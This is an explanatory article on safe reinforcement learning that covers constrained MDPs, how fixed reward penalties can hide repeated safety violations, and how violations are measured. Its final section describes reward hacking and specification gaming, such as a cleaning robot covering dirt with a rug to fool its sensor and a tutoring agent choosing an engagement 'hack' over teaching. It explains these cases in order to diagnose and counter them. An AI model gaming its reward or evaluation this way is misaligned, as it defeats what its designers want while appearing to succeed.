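# Constraint violations early in the training of learned controllers: what reward hides and how safety is measured

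## How a controller learns by trial and error, and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot, a vehicle or a power grid, by acting and receiving a numerical score for what follows. The program finds good actions by trying many, because nobody supplies the correct one for each situation. Some of the actions it tries will break rules that its designers care about. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with those rules. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Satisfying the constraints is harder during training, because the controller has to stay within limits before it has much information about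 which actions break them.

### States, actions and rewards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of test tasks for research on this problem. In one task, a small simulated robot named Point moves on a flat floor, using one motor to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a marked circle, which the simulator moves elsewhere each time the robot arrives. Round patches on the floor represent hazards. Nothing stops the robot from driving across them, but its designers want it to go around them.

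OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the standard terms, which apply to this robot. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the positions of the robot, the circle and the hazards, and the robot's speed. Sensors often deliver only part of the state, called an *observation*, though many authors write "state" for either. An *action* is one command to the motors, here two numbers between −1 and +1. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is now usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. Many policies are deliberately random. The network computes an average command, and the program adds noise before sending it to the motors, so the same situation leads to slightly different actions each time.

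An *episode* is one run, divided into time steps, from a starting position to an end. In Safety Gym, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator generates a new floor layout. At every step the environment gives a *reward*, a single number. Point earns some reward for getting closer to the circle and more for reaching it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Some formulations discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An episode's return depends partly on luck, because both the layout and the policy are random. A learning algorithm therefore tries to raise the *expected return*, written $J_r(\pi)$, which is the average return over all the episodes that a policy $\pi$ could produce.

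In each training cycle, the robot runs its current policy for a batch of steps. The algorithm then estimates which actions led to more reward than the policy usually collects from the same situation, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. The next cycle starts with the updated policy. Ray and colleagues trained Point for ten million steps, or about 330 batches of 30,000 steps (thirty episodes) each.

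Through this cycle, the robot can learn only about actions it has tried. If Point always took the same wide detour, its data would include nothing about the short cut and could not show whether the short cut is better. The learner therefore has to spend some of its time on actions with unknown results instead of actions that already look good. This is called *exploration*, and Ray and colleagues treat its danger as a natural consequence of learning by trial and error. They add that standard algorithms which keep neither a model of the world nor a store of old experience must "continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

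### A separate signal for safety

Point's reward does not depend on hazards, so a policy that drives through them can score about the same as one that mostly avoids them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) show this with a pair of episodes from a similar task in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark in the style of Safety Gym. A policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A policy trained with CRPO, an algorithm designed to respect a safety limit, went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

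To tell them apart, the environment has to issue a second number at each step, the *cost*. In Safety Gym the cost $c_t$ is by default 1 if the robot did something unsafe on step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the simulator keeps it apart from the reward. With both signals in hand a designer can state the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an episode, computed like the expected return but with costs in place of rewards, and $d$ is the *cost limit*, which the designer picks. This kind of problem is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Researchers usually credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. The policies that meet all the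 limits form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected return.

Ray and colleagues argue for setting a limit on cost rather than minimizing it, because safety requirements generally have a saturation point. Once a system meets the requirement, lowering the cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer. Task performance has no such point, so safety and performance are treated differently.

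The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable and which of them is best. As Ray and colleagues explicitly note, it does not by itself provide a way to stay acceptable while exploring, or a way to score a training run on how well it did so. A run passes through hundreds of policies. Even if every policy before the last exceeds $d$, the algorithm has succeeded by the definition above as long as the last one solves the problem.

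### Unsafe steps and overruns

Researchers use the word "violation" for two quantities that can differ completely. Some count the moments at which something unsafe happened, while others measure how far a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. It is clearest to use *violation* for a single time step on which the controller breaks a safety rule, and *overrun* for the excess in expected cost.

Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps. A policy that spends an average of 20 steps per episode inside a hazard will commit about 2,000 violations in a hundred episodes. Its overrun is zero because 20 is less than 25, so it counts as safe under the CMDP. A policy that averages 40 unsafe steps has an overrun of 15. If Point trained for its ten million steps with every policy exactly at the limit, it would spend 250,000 steps doing something unsafe without a single overrun. Violations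 and overruns coincide only if $d$ is zero, because any chance of an unsafe step then puts a policy over the limit.

Both usages are current. In *CSPO*, a training method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use "constraint violation" for $J_c(\pi) - d$. Ray and colleagues report a "normalized constraint violation" based on $\max(0, J_c - d)$, so a policy under the limit scores zero however many hazards it crosses. *CAPSULE* (2026) instead reports the number of safety violations that simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, commit. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a unit in between, the percentage of episodes with a violation. It reports 4.6% for ordinary PPO, which does not show how many unsafe steps each of those episodes contained.

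Even a total cost does not always count steps. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, some costs grow with how deep the robot goes into a hazard, or how far a walking figure extends above a low ceiling. A cost of 25 could come from 25 bad steps or a hundred mild ones. Readers therefore need to know the unit and the limit to interpret a claim of "zero violations".

### Training runs, test episodes and final policies

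It also matters whether the number describes the controller as it explores while learning, the controller in separate test episodes that researchers run at intervals during training, or the final policy.

A robot can behave differently in test episodes than it did during training. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a widely used learning algorithm, the program drops the random noise at test time and uses the average command, which tends to improve performance. A robot whose average command takes it narrowly past a hazard may therefore avoid the hazard in every test but still clip it occasionally in training, when the noise is on. The results in *CAPSULE* come entirely from test episodes, ten after each training update, so they are good evidence about the policies that training produced but weaker evidence about what the robot did during training.

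*MC-CPO* (2026) describes a starker case. In its experiments on an automated tutoring system, one version had a filter that screened actions only during evaluation. That version trained exactly as the unconstrained one did, and the unconstrained one ended up breaking constraints in nearly every episode. Someone who saw only the filtered evaluation would have missed these violations.

Most comparisons rank methods by their final policy. Tomilin and colleagues train each method for 500 million steps, average the cost of the last policy over 128 test episodes, and call it safe if the result is below 25. They report violations during training in an appendix. Giving priority to the final policy makes sense if training happens in a simulator and only the finished controller is used in the real world, but much less sense if a robot learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues expected more real-world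 training, and recommended that measures of safety cover all of the learner's experience, not just separate tests. They chose the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training.

### Why the early period is different

A neural network typically starts training with random weights, so its first policy isn't based on anything about the task. Some algorithms don't use the network at all at first. For a fixed number of steps, OpenAI's version of Soft Actor-Critic chooses actions uniformly at random from the motors' full range to collect varied data. The controller is then exploring most widely, and it has no estimates of which actions lead to constraint violations to guide it.

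A theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this clearly. The learner first gathers enough data to find a safe policy, and the policies it runs during this estimation phase may be unsafe. Afterwards, with high probability, every policy it runs respects the limits. The total of all overruns therefore has an upper bound that does not depend on how long training continues. Training with neural networks is less tidy, but the constrained learner in *MC-CPO* follows a similar course, with a violation rate that stays near zero "after initial transients".

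The early period of training does not always have the most violations. The unconstrained learner in *MC-CPO* got worse as it trained, and by the end it chose the forbidden action almost every time because that action earned reward. A robot that enters hazards through clumsiness at first may cross them more efficiently once it is skilled, if it has no incentive to avoid them. The early period is different because a method that has to learn its constraints from experience cannot have learned them yet. Better training can shorten that period, but removing it requires information from another source, such as earlier data, a model of the robot or a known safe starting policy.

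### What a constraint can require

The CMDP above limits an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They differ in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step, and in how certain compliance has to be. Three families are enough for most purposes.

A constraint on average cost requires $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$. This is the most widely used type, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as return, so the same algorithms can handle both. A Lagrange multiplier (a penalty weight adjusted during training) combines the two. The constraint allows a high-cost episode if lower-cost ones offset it.

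A chance constraint limits a probability instead: the chance that an episode contains any unsafe state at all must be at most some small number $p$. This is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often replace it with a limit on an average, using the fact that

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The probability that an episode contains any unsafe steps is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. If that expected number is at most 0.05, the probability is at most one in twenty. The usual benchmark limit of 25 puts no useful bound on the probability, since no probability exceeds 1.

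The strictest family of formulations requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step, with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque, where exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware, so limiting the average is not enough. Designers often enforce such rules with a safety filter outside the policy, which replaces unsafe actions before they reach the motors. According to Wachi and colleagues, formulations that require certainty usually provide more safety but less reward.

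The choice of family also tends to determine when a method offers any safety guarantee. The survey's table shows whether theory guarantees each algorithm's safety during training, after convergence (once the policy has mostly stopped changing), or not at all. Of the eighteen algorithms it lists that learn by interacting with their environment under a constraint on average cumulative cost, one, DOPE, has a guarantee that covers training. Seven of the eight methods it lists for a fixed limit at every step have such a guarantee.

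## Aggregate reward and how it hides repeated violations

Instead of setting a separate limit on violations, many designers subtract a *fixed penalty* from the reward for each violation and train on the resulting total, the *aggregate reward*. Any standard algorithm can maximise this total. But it can rise while violations continue or even increase, so a rising curve can wrongly suggest that safety is improving along with the task. If the designer raises the penalty to prevent this, the robot may end up standing still.

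### A delivery robot with two routes

Consider a robot that earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers. It commits a violation on every time step that it spends in a pedestrian area. A safe route around the area allows 4 deliveries per episode and no violations. A fast route through it allows 7 deliveries and 20 violations. Before training, the robot drives more or less at random and averages half a delivery and 40 violations. The numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. If the penalty is $p$, an episode's total is

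$$10 \times \text{deliveries} \;-\; p \times \text{violations}.$$

| Behaviour | Deliveries | Violations | Total at $p = 1$ | Total at $p = 1.5$ | Total at $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 40 | −35 | −55 | −75 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe route | 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fast route | 7 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

At a penalty of 1 point per violation, the fast route scores 50 points and the other route scores 40. The fast route's three extra deliveries add 30 points, but it also causes 20 violations, so the two routes score the same at a penalty of 30/20, or 1.5. Below that penalty, an algorithm that works perfectly will teach the robot to drive through the pedestrian area.

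The reward curve does not show this. It rises 85 points, from −35 to 50, with 65 points coming from extra deliveries and only 20 from fewer violations. The trained robot still commits 20 violations per episode, half as many as when it drove at random. More training will not remove them, because the fast route is the best policy under this reward.

The curve can also rise while safety gets worse. Suppose the robot first learns the safe route, for a total of 40, and later discovers the fast one. Its total rises to 50 while its violations go from zero to 20 per episode, so someone watching only the total would see an improvement.

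OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, describes the same situation with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable. The post reports that this had already happened with agents trained without constraints.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated the return each gave to two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. The paper then calculated how often a car could crash before its expected return from driving fell below the return from staying parked. Even under the strictest reward function, driving had the higher expected return for a car that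 crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

### When violations dominate the total

At a penalty of 2, the safe route beats the fast one by 40 to 30, so the reward ranks the finished policies correctly. The problem is now at the start of training. The untrained robot scores −75, and it can gain 75 points by stopping, without learning anything about the streets or the parcels. Learning the safe route would gain it another 40, but it would first pass through policies that score less than zero. For example, a half-trained robot that makes 2 deliveries with 15 violations gets 20 − 30 = −10. At this penalty, moving scores better than stopping only if the robot commits fewer than five violations per delivery, and the untrained robot commits 80.

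Standing still can therefore be a *local optimum*, a policy that scores better than any similar policy even though a better, less similar one exists. It is also hard to leave, because a stationary robot collects no data about deliveries. At a penalty of 1, the reward from deliveries hid the violations, whereas here the violations dominate the total so heavily that the robot has little reason to attempt the task.

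At a penalty of 1, stopping also scores 35 points more than random driving. The untrained robot's total is $5 - 40p$, which is above zero only if the penalty is below 0.125, but the correct final ranking requires a penalty above 1.5, so no constant penalty meets both conditions. Some runs will still succeed, because random exploration may carry the robot past the bad stretch, but the reward makes success less likely.

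Real training runs get stuck this way. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. With low penalties on joint torque and speed, the robot moved unnaturally, and with high penalties it stood still. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same tendency and explains that standing still satisfies several penalty terms at once.

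Most of those penalties were about smooth, efficient motion. *Trajectory First* (2025) is closer to the delivery robot because it deliberately set collision penalties much too high, in a task where a robot has to press a button. With Domino, an existing learning method, the robot avoided touching the button, and final returns were near zero. A second method, which first searched for successful movements and started learning from those, still solved the task under the same penalties. So a penalty that is too high for an untrained robot may be manageable for one that starts with some skill.

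Two common remedies are to phase in the penalties and to reward the robot for moving. The ANYmal training multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1. Each update raised the factor to the power 0.997, which puts it at about 0.61 after 300 updates and 0.94 after 1,000. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) added a bonus for staying close to the commanded speed because a legged robot trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a car-like robot to get out of dead ends. It subtracted 500 points for a crash and 100 for a lesser collision, but added a small reward for any driving or turning to discourage freezing.

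Phasing in a penalty has a drawback if violations during training matter, because the penalty is lowest when the robot commits the most violations. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty starts at 0.1. Random driving then scores 1, slightly more than standing still, so the robot keeps driving. It will probably learn the fast route first, because that route scores 68 and the slower one scores 40, and then have to unlearn it once the penalty passes 1.5. This drawback did not matter for the ANYmal controllers, which trained only in simulation, where their falls damaged nothing.

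### What averaging removes

Aggregate reward, like many other numbers that researchers use to judge a training run, combines different quantities into one. Information about violations can be lost when values are combined across reward terms, across the steps of an episode, or across episodes or whole training runs.

Adding reward terms together can give different behaviours the same score. At a penalty of 1 per violation, the delivery robot scores 40 with 4 deliveries and no violations, with 5 deliveries and 10 violations, or with 6 deliveries and 20 violations. A designer can see the difference with little effort by plotting deliveries and violations separately, but an algorithm that trains on the sum still ranks all three policies equally.

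Adding up violations across the steps of an episode hides when they happened and how they were grouped. An episode with 20 violations might include one long drive through a crowd or 20 brief cuts across a corner, which pose different risks to pedestrians. A limit on an average has the same effect. A robot that must keep its average motor torque at or below 0.4 can spend half the episode at 0.2 and the other half at 0.6.

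Averaging across episodes can hide a dangerous start. If the delivery robot commits 40 violations in each of its first 100 episodes and none in the next 900, it has committed 4,000 violations, or 4 per episode. If it trains for 10,000 episodes instead, the same 4,000 violations average only 0.4 per episode. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is this kind of average, but they acknowledge that a much longer run can hide bad behaviour early in training. They also point out that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

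Researchers then average over several training runs that differ only in their random seed. If nine of ten runs produce final policies with a cost of 10 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 110, the mean is 20. This is below the usual limit of 25, so the method passes even though one policy in ten is far over the limit. Error bars help only if there are enough runs. When Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times per task, they found two tasks on which the first three runs gave closely matching results by chance, but the other 17 contradicted those results.

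### Two arguments against a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues make two arguments against putting safety into the reward as a fixed penalty. First, they argue that a designer cannot translate a safety requirement into the right penalty and check the result before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, they argue that a penalty offers no protection during training, because it can make the best policy safe without requiring the policies along the way to be safe. They say that researchers had already observed both problems in practice, and they cite three earlier studies, including one by Dalal and colleagues.

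The delivery robot shows why the translation is difficult. The break-even penalty of 1.5 was easy to calculate because the table lists what each route achieves, but in practice the designer learns that only by training the robot. Some checks need no training. For the comparison in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, anyone can work out the return of a parked car and of a car that crashes halfway. Such a check can reveal that a penalty is far too low, but the designer can't use it to find the penalty that will produce a particular rate of violations.

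There may be no penalty that produces the violation rate the designer wants. Suppose the designer would accept an average of 5 violations per episode. The best policy within that limit takes the fast route in a quarter of episodes and the safe one in the rest, for an average of 4.75 deliveries. With any penalty below 1.5, the robot maximises its total by always taking the fast route and commits 20 violations per episode, while with any penalty above 1.5 it always takes the safe route and commits none. At exactly 1.5, every mixture of the two routes scores 40, so the reward does not favour the desired mixture over any other.

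Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger version of this with a small example. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the solution is to go right up to the limit, at $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the limit with a penalty gives

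$$\min_{x}\; \cos x + c \sin x .$$

For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where the sine is 0 but the cosine is at its worst value, 1. At $c = 1$, the two ends have the same value. No coefficient gives the right answer, because the penalised function curves downwards between the two ends, so its minimum is never between them. The same paper shows that a correct coefficient does exist in convex problems, where the objective and the constraint are both bowl-shaped. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and even in a convex one the designer still has to find the coefficient.

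### Can the designer just tune the penalty?

Designers can, however, tune a penalty as they tune other settings. They can train with one value, count the violations, adjust the value and train again. The two arguments above don't rule this out, at least if only the final policy matters.

Tuning the penalty coefficient sometimes works well. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an experiment that required removing at least half of a neural network's weights. They used bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a coefficient that is too low and one that is too high. It took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, while a constrained method needs one. In the simulator built by Tomilin and colleagues, a 500-million-step run of PPO on a simple robot-arm task takes 13 minutes, so seven runs would take about an hour and a half, which is a minor nuisance.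 Seven runs would be seriously expensive for a large model or a robot that learns on real streets.

Setting the penalty far above any plausible break-even value, to avoid searching for the right one, makes freezing more likely and learning noisier. At a penalty of 100, one unlucky time step cancels the reward from ten deliveries. Belouadah and colleagues note that large penalties can increase the variance of the gradient (the algorithm's estimate of how to change the policy) and make behaviour too cautious.

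A penalty that works in one place may also fail in another. If the delivery robot moves to a district where the fast route allows 9 deliveries instead of 7, the break-even penalty rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With the penalty of 2 that produced safe driving in the old district, the fast route now scores 50 and the safe route 40. A limit on violations would need no change. Tomilin and colleagues found large differences between tasks with a fixed-penalty baseline, which used a weight of 1 throughout and met the limit on 88% of easy tasks and 25% of the hardest. Against a cost limit of 25, its final cost was 0.4 for a humanoid with a speed limit at medium difficulty and 418 for a robot pushing a block at the highest difficulty. PPO, with no penalty, reached 461 on the block-pushing task, so the penalty reduced the cost only slightly there. These results are evidence against reusing one weight everywhere,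 but weaker evidence about weights tuned for each task.

Other recent papers did tune the penalty, with mixed success. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in several simulated environments. The goal was to find the largest value up to which the robot kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. In a car-navigation task called CarGoal, none of the eight qualified, so the paper used 0.3, which came closest. A smaller value might have qualified, but the designers could not have known in advance that their range started too high. *MC-CPO* varied the penalty from 0.05 to 5 in its larger simulated tutoring system, and it made no real difference.

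The search also grows quickly when there are several safety rules, because the penalties interact. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) needed five penalties for its fixed-penalty baseline. It tested four combinations for 250 episodes each, with the same random seed, and kept the best one. Testing so few is reasonable, since trying eight values for each penalty would take 32,768 runs, but it leaves most combinations untested. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that a reward tuned by trial and error may also overfit to the conditions of the trials. It may suit one algorithm, or the short runs designers use for tuning, and then behave differently in the longer run that produces the final policy.

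### A sweep from 0.00001 to 100

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the widest sweeps of penalties. It used five standard simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer), each rewarded for moving well and required to keep its average torque per motor at or below 0.4. The penalty on each step was the torque multiplied by a weight. The sweep covered eight weights from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the last, and every training run lasted one million steps.

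As expected, weights of 0.1 and below often gave higher reward and more torque than weights of 1, 10 and 100. With the two smallest weights, Ant scored about 4,000 and HalfCheetah about 7,500. Swimmer reached 200 with a weight of 0.1. No single weight worked well for all five robots. Hu and colleagues caution that raising the weight made a robot more likely to meet the limit but did not ensure it.

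In their learning curves for the three largest weights, HalfCheetah's torque fell quickly at the start, then rose along with the reward between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Walker2d and Hopper showed similar increases. Anyone who stopped checking after the early improvement would have missed these increases.

This rise cannot be blamed on the penalty alone, because the training method was a hybrid. It combined an ordinary learner, whose reward included the penalty, with an evolutionary algorithm that kept a population of policies, selected those with the highest reward without considering torque, and varied them to produce new ones. Both halves added their experience to a shared store. Hu and colleagues think that experience from policies chosen only for reward gradually filled the store and pulled the learner toward those policies. An ordinary learner with the same penalties might not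 have got worse in the middle of training.

The sweep also doesn't show that an automatically adjusted penalty would have done better. In a second comparison, Hu and colleagues used the weight they judged best, 0.001, and the hybrid met the torque limit only on Ant. A version that adjusted its penalty during training also met the limit only on Ant. Their own method, which also took torque into account when selecting policies, met it on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, and no method met it on the remaining two tasks. The sweep is good evidence that the right weight varies between tasks and that a high weight doesn't guarantee meeting the limit, but it is weak evidence about penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning.

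### Penalties and constraints compared

Ramirez and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though with a classifier instead of a robot. The classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They trained it with 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers in a constrained method that adjusts its penalty during training. In that method, the number sets only how fast the penalty changes. Fifteen of the 20 hit the 70% target. Accuracy was 84% with the constrained method and 74% with the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

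They concede that a finer search between 1 and about 2.15 might well have found a fixed penalty that worked. The constrained method's advantage is that a rough guess is usually good enough. It also takes little extra computing time, about 5% in this experiment. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar result. A controller with an adjustable penalty had the lowest violation rate of the versions compared, and small fixed penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs.

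Ramirez and colleagues still recommend fixed penalties for preferences, such as lower energy use, where more of one thing can fairly make up for less of another and no particular threshold matters. They accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often an adequate baseline, and that constrained methods can oscillate or fail to converge. But they object to using a penalty for a requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable. Others can check whether a controller meets a limit of five violations per episode, and loosening that limit to ten is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 1.6 to 1.4 looks like routine tuning, even though it has a far greater effect on the delivery robot.

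Tuning, however, does not address Ray and colleagues' other argument, that a fixed penalty gives no protection during training. The robot has to enter the pedestrian area before it can learn from a penalty of any size. Searching for a better value adds more violations, because each run begins with an untrained robot. If every run includes 100 episodes of random driving, seven runs add up to 28,000 violations before the designer has a penalty to use.

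Ray and colleagues say that constraints also resolve this problem, but only if the algorithm satisfies them while it explores. Early in training, the power-plant controller followed the demand for power closely but violated its temperature constraints. It satisfied them only later, as its adjustable penalty grew.

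## Reward hacking, wrong penalties and exploration errors

A controller that keeps breaking its safety rules while its reward rises may not have learned enough yet, or the penalty for violations may be too low. The controller may also have found a way to score well that its designers didn't intend, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. More training fixes only the first problem, and a higher penalty helps only if the reward counts the violations.

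### What counts as reward hacking

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tasks with two scores. As Çağatan and Zhao (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the learner receives the *observed reward* $R$ but never sees the *performance function* $R^*$, which measures what the designer wanted. The two scores differ in the "specification" tasks but are identical in the "robustness" tasks, so a failure in a robustness task cannot be caused by the reward.

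Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022 that uses the same pair of scores. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the observed reward and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true one. The pair is *hackable* if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

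Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes the policy worse. Hackability depends only on the two scores and the available policies, so a reward can be hackable before training starts. Hacking happens when training makes such a switch. A reward can also be inaccurate without being hackable. For example, a reward that counts every delivery twice gives the wrong totals but still ranks all policies correctly.

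The delivery robot with a penalty of 1 fits this definition if its designer prefers the safe route, since the fast route scores 50 and the safe one 40. However, the reward does penalize all 20 of the robot's violations, but by too little. When diagnosing a training run, it helps to call this a wrong penalty and reserve "reward hacking" for cases where the score rises through something the reward omits or records incorrectly.

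### Telling the causes apart

| Cause of violations | Train longer | Raise the penalty | Compare with a score the learner never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Violations fall | Not needed | Both scores rise together |
| Penalty too low | Violations persist or increase | Violations fall once the penalty passes break-even | The recorded violations explain the gap |
| Reward hacking | Violations persist or increase | Little changes, or the learner finds another unrecorded behaviour | Observed score rises while the hidden one stalls or falls |

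Each test can mislead. For example, longer training will not help a robot that has settled into standing still, even though its problem is that it hasn't found a better behaviour. A more decisive check is to score a policy known to be good, such as a hand-written one, with the training reward. If it scores higher than the learned policy, training has failed to find behaviour that earns more reward, and if it scores lower, the problem is in the reward itself.

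Changing a penalty's weight has no effect if the quantity it multiplies hardly varies. In the larger tutoring system of *MC-CPO*, varying the weight between 0.05 and 5 made no difference because the weight multiplied the student's gain in mastery at each step, and with long chains of prerequisites that gain was close to zero. A designer who saw only the flat results might have diagnosed reward hacking that no penalty could fix, even though training had never really applied the penalty.

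When designers use the hidden score to choose between training runs, they optimise for it indirectly, so it gradually stops being an independent check.

### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) introduces a task in which the hack is easy to see. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so a rug raises the score as much as vacuuming does. The true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

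Before training anything, Osei tried two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. Hiding dirt and cleaning it earned almost the same sensor score. The policy that covered all dirt averaged 24.0, the maximum, and delivered nothing, while the one that always used the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward came from the sensor, plus a small bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. The bonus took a form that does not change which policy is best. The final policy scored 23, covered two cells and delivered nothing. The true score stayed near zero throughout, with no sign that more training would have helped.

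The remedy was a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Training subtracted 2 points per unit of cost. Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the weight never changed, so it was a fixed penalty. What makes it work is the choice of cost. The robot can remove a unit of dirt from the sensor's view in only three ways: by delivering it, covering it, or picking it up and never delivering it. In every episode, therefore,

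$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

With a penalty of $p$ per unit of cost, and leaving the approach bonus aside, the robot's total is

$$\text{sensor gain} - p \times \text{cost} = \text{deliveries} + (1 - p) \times \text{cost}.$$

At $p = 1$ the total equals the number of deliveries, even though the robot never receives the true score. At Osei's value of 2, each covered cell lowers the total by one point. A designer can work out this break-even penalty before training only because the environment allows few ways to cheat and the penalty applies to all of them. A real robot might push dirt under a sofa, and then the equation would fail. Osei also warns against assuming that it carries over to other environments.

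After 800 episodes with the penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei describes this policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the episode has a cost of 1 by the paper's accounting. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been carrying a unit when time ran out.

Correcting the reward was not enough. Covering dirt takes one action, whereas a delivery requires the robot to reach the dirt, vacuum it, travel to the bin and drop it. Random exploration therefore finds the rug quickly but seldom completes a delivery. To address this, Osei recorded 20 episodes of proper cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, these demonstrations shared a memory of 10,000 steps, or 250 episodes, with the robot's own experience, and new experience eventually overwrote them. The robot's deliveries then fell back towards the level of the original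 agent. Because the reward was already correct, this failure was an exploration error.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the penalised robot, unlike the original, also had demonstrations and 300 extra episodes. Osei also trained on a single layout and compared one final episode from each robot.

### A tutor that keeps students busy

The automated tutor in *MC-CPO* is rewarded when students stay engaged, for example by completing exercises, but its designers want them to learn. The study's most striking results come from its smallest test, in which each episode is a single choice between two actions. "Hack" gives a reward of 1 but breaks a constraint, while "prog" (progress) gives 0.6 and breaks none. After 20,000 episodes, averaged over ten random seeds, the unconstrained learner had a return of 0.999 and violated the constraint in 99.8%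 of episodes, while the constrained learner had a return of 0.600 and violated it in 0.07%.

The drop in return from 0.999 to 0.600 reflects the researchers' choice of 0.6 as the safe action's reward, so it doesn't measure how much reward a learner must give up to be safe. When they tried 0.5 and 0.7, the return changed accordingly. The penalty test also suggests that the problem was less serious than the action's name implies. The environment records every violation, but this learner's penalty was zero, and any fixed penalty above 0.4 would make the safe action more rewarding.

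A harder test has five concepts that build on one another and five decisions per episode. At each decision, the tutor can hack for 1 point or teach a concept for 0.6, and each attempt to teach a new concept succeeds with probability 0.8. The unconstrained learner hacked 93% of the time, while the constrained one still hacked about 30% of the time, though its rate varied widely between seeds. The table also includes the version that uses a filter only at evaluation.

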